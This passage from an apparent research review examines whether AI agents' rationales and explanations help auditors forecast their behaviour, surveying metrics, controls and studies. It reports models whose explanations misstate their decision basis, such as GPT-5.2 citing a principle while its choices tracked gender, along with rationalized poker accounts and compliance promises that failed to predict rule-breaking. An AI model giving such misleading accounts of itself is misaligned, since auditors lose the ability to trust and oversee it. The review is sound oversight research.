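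Mayne and colleagues measured how much the reader matters. They asked five language models to predict other models' answers, with and without explanations.

| Reader | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The stronger reader gained less because it could already predict more without explanations. Part of the weaker reader's gain came from wrongly predicting a changed answer less often. When a question changed slightly but the model being predicted kept its answer, Qwen3-32B predicted a new answer 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem more settled.

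Readers may also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and asked them to predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test sets where half of those outputs were wrong. A reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Readers that saw only the task description and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one case, readers scored exactly as well with a description of the "dentist" label built from words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" as with one built from "Dentistry" and "teeth."

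These readers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. But a reader can take the same shortcut with agents, forecasting whatever a sensible agent would do and being right most of the time. Poché and colleagues recommend using several readers and including more cases where the model errs. For the invented agent, that would mean oversampling defections. The auditor would then have to reweight the results, because the raw accuracy would no longer apply to ordinary play.

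Anwar and colleagues divide a reader's shortfall into two parts. An information gap means the reader misjudges what the model will do, given its reasoning. An elicitation error means the reader misjudges whether the result counts as what they are looking for, such as code that cheats on its tests. Someone forecasting C or D faces only the information gap. Someone forecasting whether an agent will do anything unsafe faces both problems, and a low score won't show which one is responsible.

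### Leakage

The problem of leakage goes back to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which had one language model predict another's answers to commonsense and logical-inference questions, with and without the other model's explanations. An explanation counted as leaking if the predicting model could get the answer from it without seeing the question. By this test, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on one dataset and 97% on the other. Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation offered anything beyond the leaked answer, though they didn't consider leaking a fault in itself.

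Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) sorts the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups, finds the accuracy gain in each, and takes the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking + gain among non-leaking)

The adjustment can reverse the ranking. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the reader predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. The LAS scores were −1.3 points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

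In that study, each explanation accompanied the answer that the reader had to predict. A rationale in an agent log accompanies an action that the log already shows, so naming that action doesn't reveal the next one. The rationale does reveal the next action if it announces it, as in "I'll defect next round." Such an announcement may be useful to an auditor if the agent follows through, but it is evidence that the agent reports its plans, not that its reasons are informative. It makes sense to report the gain both with and without these announcements.

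LAS doesn't carry over well to agent logs. In the worked example, neither sentence names a move, yet LAS is negative. The history is the same in every round the auditor examines, so a reader forecasts as well from the rationale alone as from the rationale and the log. Every round with a correct forecast therefore counts as leaking, and the gain in that group is 0.1625 / 0.875 = 0.19. In the other group, the reader with the rationale is wrong by definition, and the gain is −0.0875 / 0.125 = −0.70. The average of the two gains is −0.26, even though the rationales raised accuracy by 7.5 points. LAS is also undefined if every rationale leaks, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA*.

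Jiang and colleagues instead try to remove the words that leak the answer. A small model finds these words, and another model rewrites them to fit each possible answer. The reader then trains on all the versions, which teaches it to disregard those words. On yes-or-no questions, a bare statement of the answer scored 0.406 by plain accuracy gain, and a human-written list of relevant facts scored 0.138. With their method, the statement scored 0.038 and the facts 0.115.

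*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a different baseline, a vacuous rationale that only combines the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Jiang and colleagues object that a baseline containing the answer leaves almost nothing to predict. This is less of a problem with agents, because a program can write "Both players cooperated last round, and I cooperated again" from the log at step t without using any information from step t + 1. If these sentences help a reader predict the next choice as much as the agent's own rationales do, the agent's rationales were probably helping only by restating the log.

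### Controls

A measured gain can have several uninteresting causes, and an auditor needs a different control for each.

| Control | What the auditor does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides any mention of a possible next action | The agent simply named its next move |
| Shuffling | Swaps rationales between steps with the same history | Any text of this kind would have helped, or the rationale only reflected the history |
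| Outsider's rationales | Has another model explain the same actions from the same log | Any competent commentary would have helped |
| Splitting by episode | Puts each complete run of the agent in either the fitting data or the test data | The reader recognized a run it had already seen |
| Ceiling | Reruns the agent many times from the same point | The remaining errors are the rationales' fault |

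Masking is difficult to do well. Jiang and colleagues found that models could exploit the gaps it leaves. In English, for example, the verb form after a hidden word can reveal that the word was a negation. Synonyms can also reveal the move, since "I'll return the favor" may mean cooperation. Poché and colleagues replaced label names with codes such as "Class_1" and then tested fake explanations that only revealed which label each code stood for. These fakes scored higher than every real explanation method. An auditor can test the masking in a similar way by adding the true next move to some rationales in disguised wording and checking whether the score jumps, which would mean the masking has failed.

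The result of shuffling depends on which rationales the auditor swaps. In the worked example, shuffling across all the rounds lowers the accuracy of a reader who relies on the two sentences from 0.875 to 0.65. Accuracy falls just as much if "The end is near" appears only in the last quarter, and the drop would then wrongly suggest that the rationales add something to the round number. Shuffling separately within the last quarter and within the earlier rounds avoids this error, because every swap then exchanges identical sentences. Accuracy stays at 0.875, and the auditor correctly concludes that the rationales add nothing.

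*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The auditor repeats the shuffle, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled rationales do as well as the real ones. Long histories rarely match exactly, so there may be no rationales to swap. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem. Its method estimates how likely each rationale is given each history and favors shuffles that preserve this relationship, so the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

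An outsider must see only what the auditor sees, not the agent's hidden reasoning or later steps. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer and found that these helped readers almost as much as the model's own. Without this control, they could have credited the whole gain to the models' self-knowledge.

Splitting by episode is necessary because neighboring steps share a task, a plan and often entire phrases. If the auditor randomly assigns individual steps to the fitting and test data, a reader can learn that a certain phrase comes from a match in which the agent kept defecting. Schreiber dealt with a similar problem by excluding pairs of observations that were close together in time. For the same reason, 1,000 rounds from ten matches are much weaker evidence than one round from each of 1,000 matches.

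The highest possible NSG depends on how random the agent's choices are. Suppose reruns of the invented agent show that, from identical inputs, it cooperates 95% of the time in some rounds and 35% in the others. A forecaster could then be right at most 87.5% of the time, for an NSG of 0.375. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by having two models answer the same questions repeatedly. A forecaster who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' own explanations, NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and less for Gemma.

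## What happens when rationales are added to next-action forecasts

None of the closest studies compares forecasts of a language-model agent's next action made with and without the agent's rationales. Some researchers have forecast next actions with and without stated reasons, but the reasons came from people. Others collected agents' own reasons or promises and compared them with what the agents did, without forecasting the next step. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) compares results with the monitor's own reasoning switched on and off, rather than with and without the agent's rationales, and its action sequences are synthetic.

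### Shoppers who explained their clicks

*OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks. A browser plugin logged their clicks, their typing and the pages they saw. After certain kinds of action, it had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked the shopper for a reason. The reasons are therefore post-hoc justifications, though shoppers wrote them within moments of acting. After cleaning, the dataset (called OPeRA) held 527 shopping sessions, with 5,856 actions and 207 reasons.

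Four language models then forecast each next action from the session so far. A forecast counted as correct only if it named the right button or the exact words typed. The models made forecasts with all the information, without the shopper's persona (a profile from a survey and interviews), and without either the persona or the earlier reasons. The paper calls the last condition "without rationale," but it also lacks the persona, so the fair comparison is with the second condition, which lacks only the persona.

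| Model | Accuracy with reasons | Accuracy without reasons | Correct forecasts gained or lost by removing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% | −7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% | +2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.76% | +4 |

The last column follows from the percentages, since each model made 902 forecasts. A difference of seven could be due to chance. Suppose that removing the reasons made nine correct forecasts wrong and two wrong ones right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. With more changes in both directions, a net loss of seven would be even weaker evidence that the reasons helped.

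Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the reasons "consistently leads to performance degradation across most models and metrics." Their main results cover four models and four scores. Performance fell in ten of the 16 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. They single out forecasts of whether a session would end in a purchase or in the shopper leaving. On that score, two models got worse, one didn't change and one improved.

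One drop looks much larger than the rest. GPT-4.1's score for forecasting the type of action (a click, typing, or ending the session) fell from 45.55 to 34.93. This score is a macro F1. The F1 for one type of action is

F1 = 2 × correct / (forecast + actual)

"Forecast" is how often the model predicted that type, "actual" is how often it occurred, and "correct" is how often the prediction was right. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. The paper's error counts show how GPT-4.1 performed when it had all the information.

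| Action type | Actual | Forecast | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 786 | 819 | 737 | 0.92 |
| Typing | 76 | 54 | 26 | 0.40 |
| Ending the session | 40 | 29 | 5 | 0.14 |

The average is 0.488, which matches the published 48.78. The 40 endings make up 4% of the actions but determine a third of the score.

GPT-4.1's drop from 45.55 to 34.93 without the reasons may be an artifact of how the F1 scores were averaged. The other three models sometimes gave answers that were none of the three types, and their published averages can be reproduced only by counting such answers as a fourth type with an F1 of zero. Claude's average over the three real types, for example, would be 42.1, but the paper gives 31.58. If GPT-4.1 gave even one such answer once the reasons were removed, its average would also include a fourth type. That alone would lower it from 45.55 to 34.16, slightly below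 the published 34.93. GPT-4.1's nearly unchanged accuracy fits this explanation.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting a benefit, because shoppers gave a reason for only one action in 28. With 207 reasons across 527 sessions, at least 320 sessions had no reasons to remove. In the other sessions, a reason could only help predict the actions that came after it. If a fifth of the forecasts could use an earlier reason, and reasons raised accuracy by 4 points in those cases, accuracy over the whole test would rise by only 0.8 points. OPeRA therefore can't rule out a useful effect where reasons are available. Reporting accuracy separately for actions that followed a reason would have been more informative.

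### Filling in the missing reasons

Several of the same researchers used the dataset again in *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with a model they had trained for the task. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that forecast 7.32% of actions exactly. Training it on shoppers' sessions and then rewarding it for correct forecasts raised this to 39.58%. The trained model wrote a reason for the shopper's next action before forecasting it. The researchers report that accuracy fell when they removed the reasons, and fell again when they removed the persona.

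This result is hard to apply to an auditor's question, because the researchers simultaneously removed the reasons in the shopper's history and the reasons the model wrote before each forecast. Writing out its reasoning may have helped the model whether or not the history contained any reasons.

In addition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the reasons. It filled in the ones shoppers hadn't given, after seeing the page and the action the shopper had taken. Its reasons add nothing about the shopper that wasn't already in the log, though they could still help a weaker reader.

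The way the researchers shortened long sessions gave the reasons another advantage. When a session no longer fit into the model's input, they deleted the oldest pages but kept the old actions and reasons. A reason such as "this one has better reviews than the last" would preserve a fact from a page the model could no longer see. Rationales will probably look useful to an auditor who shortens logs this way, but a short summary of each deleted page might help just as much.

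### Choosing what a research agent should do

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *DRACULA*. They asked 19 computer scientists to use a system that writes reports from research papers. For each question, the system proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets. The users selected the actions they wanted and wrote a reason for each decision. Over five weeks, they made 8,103 decisions to accept or reject an action.

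The researchers then had GPT-5 predict each user's later decisions from different kinds of information. The scores are again macro F1, with a standard error of about 0.02.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Decisions from all users | 0.614 |
| The user's own past decisions | 0.683 |
| The user's own past decisions and reasons | 0.684 |
| Five rules the user wrote | 0.603 |
| Five rules a GPT model inferred from the user's decisions | 0.631 |
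| None (random guessing) | 0.497 |

The second and third rows are a true comparison of GPT-5's predictions with and without reasons, and the reasons made practically no difference. The reasons came from the person whose decisions GPT-5 was predicting and, unlike those in OPeRA, were not sparse.

GPT-5 could almost always infer a decision from the reason the user gave for it. Balepur and colleagues checked this before the test, dropping the cases where it failed and some poor-quality questions, which together made up less than 5% of the data. But the reasons added almost nothing to its predictions of later decisions. A test that predicts an action from its own rationale can therefore make rationales look far more useful for forecasting than they are.

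The users' rules predicted less accurately than the decisions they were supposed to summarize. Users wrote these rules after working with the system, to describe how an ideal version would behave. Rules that a model inferred from the users' decisions also predicted better than the users' own, though the difference is small compared with the standard errors. The test replaced the decision history with the rules, so it doesn't show whether an auditor, who usually has both, would predict better by using them together.

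Two features of the study may have hidden a benefit from adding reasons. The training data held about 315 decisions per user, enough to show most stable preferences without any explanation. Reasons might have helped more if GPT-5 had seen only the first ten decisions. The users were also inconsistent. Five months later, 18 of them redid their selections for four of their questions, and using the new selections to predict the old ones gave a macro F1 of only 0.672. GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same questions.

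GPT-5 may still have had room to improve, because the average covers very different people. Two users repeated their choices with scores of 0.823 and 0.945, and GPT-5 predicted their choices much less accurately. Other users had changed their goals. One first accepted an action that reinterpreted a problem, but later rejected it because they wanted solutions. An updated statement of the goal might have helped predict that rejection, whereas reasons from an earlier project would have been misleading.

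People are an imperfect stand-in for agents. A shopper may have a budget or a friend's birthday in mind that no record of clicks contains, so a shopper's reasons can add more new information than those of an agent whose whole input is in the log. The lack of any gain in DRACULA is therefore somewhat discouraging for agents. But some agents reread their own reasons and may act on them, so those reasons could affect later choices in a way that a shopper's answer to a pop-up probably doesn't.

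### Promises that every agent makes

An auditor might also ask an agent in advance what it will do. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps behaving the same way when its developer swaps the underlying language model but keeps its instructions and memories. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Its answer was a promise about its future conduct, written before it had seen the decision. They then gave it a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which complied with the rules, and pushed back on its choice.

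The test used three open models and 96 scenario variants from 12 regulated fields. Another language model rated each promise from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent's final choice complied.

| Model | Average rating of promise | Final choice broke the rules | Difference in compliance when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% | 0.5 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% | 0.8 points |
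| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% | 0.2 points |

Every promise scored at least 4, which the researchers counted as strong commitment. An auditor who sorted runs by whether the agent had made a strong commitment would have put them all in one group, including the runs that later broke the rules, so the sorting would not have improved the auditor's predictions.

The agent's past behavior was more useful than its promises, which suggested that it would never break the rules. When the researchers ran the same agent again in a fresh session, its compliance rate changed by less than one percentage point. An auditor could have used the first results to estimate how often the agent would break the rules in the second session, but not in which runs.

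The promises also did not reflect a change in behavior. Without the persona and memories instructing it to resist pressure, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to about 91%, but its promises still scored 4 or 5.

The difference between a 4 and a 5 may have carried some information. Since the ratings were whole numbers and none was below 4, GLM's average of 4.90 means that about 10% of its promises got a 4. The share was about 6% for DeepSeek and about 2% for Gemma. The models rank in the same order by how often they broke the rules, but with only three models, the match may be a coincidence. It would be better to check whether the runs with a 4 were the ones that went wrong.

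Kang and colleagues note that a more specific question might have drawn more varied answers, but they didn't test one. Almost any model trained to be helpful in an office is likely to give the same answer when asked whether it follows policy. If asked which approvals it would need before sending a particular file, it could at least give a wrong answer. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary rationales, which give reasons for specific actions and vary much more.

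### Reasons written before each move

The prisoner's dilemma tournaments are closer to an agent log, since the models wrote a reason before every move. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a language model arrives at its move by writing the reason, and that it has no separate thinking process for the text to report.

Payne and Alloui-Cros base their evidence on about 3,200 rationales, a tenth of the total. Two language models labeled whether each one mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included reasoning about the opponent. Cooperation tended to be lower when the rationale included reasoning about the opponent. In the tournament with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 74% of the cases with such reasoning and in all 13 cases without it. Payne and Alloui-Cros say that a model producing after-the-fact justifications wouldn't need to vary its style so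 predictably.

But the match history alone could produce this pattern. Players have no opponent behavior to discuss in the first round, and in long matches they usually open by cooperating. If opening rounds supply many of the rationales that don't reason about the opponent, those rationales should become more common as matches get shorter, and they do, at nearly the same rate.

| Chance of ending after each round | Share of rounds that open a match | Gemini rationales without reasoning about the opponent |
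|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10% | 8% |
| 25% | 25% | 19% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% |

The middle column follows from the rules of the game, assuming that Gemini's matches had typical lengths. Opening rounds are a plausible source of much of the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because the researchers also found later rationales that didn't discuss the opponent.

A second piece of evidence avoids this problem because all of its cases come from after the first round. After an opponent had defected, OpenAI's model retaliated 76.2% of the time when it reasoned about the opponent, and never when it didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%. But these cases still mix different histories. A model has more to write about when an opponent has just defected for the fifth time than when it has defected only once, and is also more likely to retaliate.

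The labels are another problem. One labeling model counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy, while the other counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves. Under the looser standard, "they defected, so I will defect" counts as reasoning about the opponent. Because that sentence also announces the move, a correlation between the label and the move is unsurprising.

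Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that Gemini reasoned about its opponent less often after a defection (70.2% of the time) than after cooperation (78.5%). They take this as a sign that the reasoning responds to events. It does, but a model that chose its move first and justified it afterwards could also easily write something different after a defection, because it would be reading a different history.

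Their best example is a miscalculation by Gemini. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always defected. In one match, however, it calculated that it could expect four rounds, when the correct figure was about 1.3, and decided to cooperate because there would be time to build trust. An unusual move following an unusual error is what one would expect if the written calculation affected the choice. But this is only one case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced a calculation that supported cooperating. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the move changes.

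Even if the finding is right, it concerns the move that comes with the rationale. An auditor reading the log already knows that move and wants to predict the next one, which these models chose without seeing their earlier rationales.

A simple cue that works in one tournament may also fail in another. In the tournament with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated less than usual when it mentioned how long the match might last (62.5%, compared with 81.6%). In a tournament where the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random, it cooperated far more when it mentioned this (93.4%, compared with 13.6%, although the 13.6% comes from only 22 rationales). An auditor who had learned from the first tournament to treat such remarks as a sign of defection would have been badly wrong in the second.

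### Poker players whose accounts don't match their play

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked agents' accounts against facts about the poker game they were playing. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against one another and against simple programs with fixed styles. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer gradually reveals five shared ones. Before each action, a model wrote a short explanation and filled in a structured record of its decision. It also had an estimate of its chance of winning.

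Two auditors then assessed 2,427 of these accounts. One was a set of fixed rules that checked for contradictions and missing claims. The other was a language model that read each account along with the game state and the action.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalized, according to rules | Rationalized, according to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
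| Three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues use "rationalized" in an unusual sense, for accounts that contradict the action or the state of the game, justify the action implausibly, or leave out an important consideration. These criteria don't show what caused the action. A player might raise because it has overestimated its hand and honestly report that estimate, and an auditor could reject the account because the estimate was wrong. An account could also fit every fact about the game and have nothing to do with the choice.

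The number of accounts flagged as rationalized depends heavily on the auditor. At most stages, the model flagged about twice as many as the rules did. The model flagged 77% of accounts of risky actions and 38% of accounts of other actions. The rules flagged 100% of accounts of risky actions and 11% of the others, so they were probably detecting the risk itself, at least in part.

Both auditors nevertheless found more faults once the shared cards appeared and decisions became more complicated. If this holds for other agents, it is a problem for forecasting, because auditors often most need help with complicated decisions. From a record of past play, an auditor may already be able to predict that a cautious player will fold a weak hand before seeing any shared cards. But the study doesn't measure whether the faulty accounts were worse at predicting the next action. An auditor could still use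 a faulty account to predict a bluff if the player always wrote the same implausible excuse before bluffing.

TriEx also recorded text that the agents did use later. After each hand, every model updated a profile of each opponent, with numbers for traits such as aggressiveness, and received these profiles again when it next had to act. The researchers changed one number at a time and reran the decision. Changing the number for aggressiveness changed the action in 26% of cases, and changing the one for risk tolerance did so in 27%. Almost nine in ten of these changes in action went in the expected direction.

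An auditor who wants to forecast such an agent should therefore read its notes on opponents. The agent receives these notes as input, so they belong in the behavior-only baseline with the cards and the bets. The intervention changed only the numbers, so it provides no evidence about the agents' written justifications for those numbers.

### Correct forecasts from wrong explanations

An older experiment shows that either an explanation or the forecast based on it can be right when the other is wrong. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model explain the behavior of simulated rescue workers moving through a grid of rooms, then use its explanation to predict each worker's next action. The explanations were an outsider's, since the workers couldn't write.

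Some workers ignored the victims and rubble and walked a fixed route. Given examples of what such a worker had done in various situations, the language model identified the strategy in only 5% of cases and never correctly explained the next action. Yet it predicted that action correctly 65% of the time, according to the results table. It had detected that the worker kept moving north and south, and it took into account that a worker at the northern edge could go no farther.

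When it instead received simple rules that imitated the worker's choices, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next action in only 40%. The rules covered the current move but often left out information the worker needed for the next one. With 20 cases in each group, the difference between 65% and 40% could be chance. The same problem appeared with workers who were about to complete a goal, such as clearing rubble as soon as they found it. The explanation always named the goal correctly, but only 40% of the next-action forecasts were right.

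An agent's own rationale may have the same limitation. "I'm opening this file to find the error" can accurately explain why the agent opened the file, but it gives an auditor little help in predicting what the agent will do once it has found the error.

Zhang and colleagues asked for an explanation in every condition, so their experiment can't show whether explaining first improved the forecasts. The experiment also used a 2023 language model, and a current one might detect both the pattern and the strategy behind it.

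### Running the missing comparison

The prisoner's dilemma tournaments would be a good place to start because Payne and Alloui-Cros have released their code and output files. A researcher could forecast each move from the earlier moves, the round number and the chance of the match ending, then add the rationale from the previous round and see whether the forecasts improve.

It would make sense to focus on rounds where past behavior leaves the next action uncertain. After mutual cooperation in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, both gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash cooperated again 99.2% of the time. Always forecasting cooperation there would be wrong in fewer than one round in 100, so even perfect rationales could hardly improve on it. But after gpt-4o-mini defected against a cooperating opponent in the tournament with a 25% chance of ending, it cooperated in the next round 55.9%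 of the time. A rationale that revealed whether it intended to cooperate could be very valuable in those rounds.

Suppose adding rationales corrected 4% of the forecasts and spoiled another 2%, for a net gain of two percentage points. The test would need about 1,200 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. Rounds from the same match aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. OPeRA's 902 forecasts would have been too few even if shoppers had explained every click.

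These tournaments could only answer the question for agents that don't see their old rationales. A plan that an agent rereads at every step might predict its actions much better than a comment it never sees again. To measure this, a researcher would need logs from the same agent on the same tasks, with its earlier rationales left in its input in some runs and deleted in others. The researcher would then have to compare forecasts made with and without rationales separately for each kind of run, because deleting rationales from the agent's input may also change what it does.

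## Using an explanation to predict choices in changed situations

Researchers have often compared predictions made with and without a model's explanation for single questions, but this comparison is missing for agent logs. In these studies, a model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer to a related question, called a counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the model the counterfactual and score both predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a model that explains a hiring decision by writing that it does not consider gender. An observer who believes this will predict the same decision for an applicant who differs only in gender.

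### An early version without a baseline

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this idea to explanations that language models write freely. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

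Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They found an implied answer for about 59% of the questions. In those cases, the implied answer matched GPT-3.5's actual answer about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%.

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without them. A coin flip would be right half the time on such questions, and assuming that the model will repeat its original answer might do better. The score also leaves out the 41% of questions for which the explanation implied no answer, and an auditor would have to forecast those too.

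The study shows that readers relied on the content of the explanations. When Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had rejected, the match rate fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The study also gives reason not to judge rationales by how convincing they sound, because people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had a correlation of only 0.012 with how well it predicted the model's answers. Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the first correlation is so close to zero.

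### Gains across 18 models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The second question in each pair, the counterfactual, used another record from the same table that differed in at most two features.

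Using real records avoids impossible cases. An older method that changes one feature at a time moved a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but left her recorded as having gone through menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

Five language models made the predictions, and four of them were also among the 18. The explanations improved the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the baseline's errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

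| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models gave poor explanations, but quality showed no clear trend above a modest size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG. Longer reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly but had no effect on GPT-5.2's.

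The subject of the question mattered more. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause. But they also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, and NSG was low there too, at 9.4% and 2.9%. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that explanations which help predict an agent's routine classifications will also help predict its ethical choices.

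One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead an auditor. GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It went straight, citing a "principle of not taking active measures." When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. GPT-5.2's first explanation never mentions gender, so an auditor who had read it would have confidently predicted that the model would go straight again. From the two decisions alone, an auditor might suspect that GPT-5.2 spares women, since the men die both times.

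Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the counterfactual wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply be hard to predict. But it also excludes explanations that misled only three or four predictors.

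They also looked for features that made such failures more likely. In the income dataset, where models guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, all five predictors were wrong more often when the two records differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had no such effect on average, though there were individual exceptions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its income prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, after giving an explanation that mentioned neither.

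Explanations were more useful for predicting a model's choices when the model reported higher confidence in its answer. They raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model labeled its confidence high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. However, the models were right about the patient or employee slightly less often when they reported high confidence. If the same holds for agents, an auditor could give more weight to a rationale from a confident agent, even when its confidence is a poor guide to whether the action was correct.

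### How much an outsider could have supplied

As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table uses the three best models in each family. Its last column is the NSG from other models' explanations divided by the NSG from the model's own.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Advantage of own | Share an outsider supplies |
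|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. The baseline is wrong on a little under 30% of pairs, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG means roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100.

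A case from the employee data shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had longer tenure and more education, and GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five predictors expected the change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Claude's.

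Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to how they decide, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. That information could more simply come from the hidden reasoning that many of these models write before replying. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning and still have an advantage, but it is the smallest, and it falls to 0.8 points when the comparison includes all the Gemma models instead of only the best three.

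The outsider had to be a model that had independently reached the same answer, so it may have used similar criteria. That makes it a demanding comparison for an auditor. But it had no other information about the agent, which made it easier to beat. An outsider given a hundred of the agent's past decisions could tailor its explanation to them, and might close the remaining gap.

### Whether it matters when the model wrote the explanation

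Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer, so their main results mix post-hoc justifications with rationales written before the answer. Other studies have compared the two directly.

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning to be more predictive when it was written before the answer, because the answer then depends on it. They found no clear difference between reasoning written before and after. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reached the same conclusion with a baseline. It also used StrategyQA questions, altered in seven ways. Language models made some of the alterations, and others followed fixed rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

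The same researchers got a very different result in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). In that study, three small open models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage.

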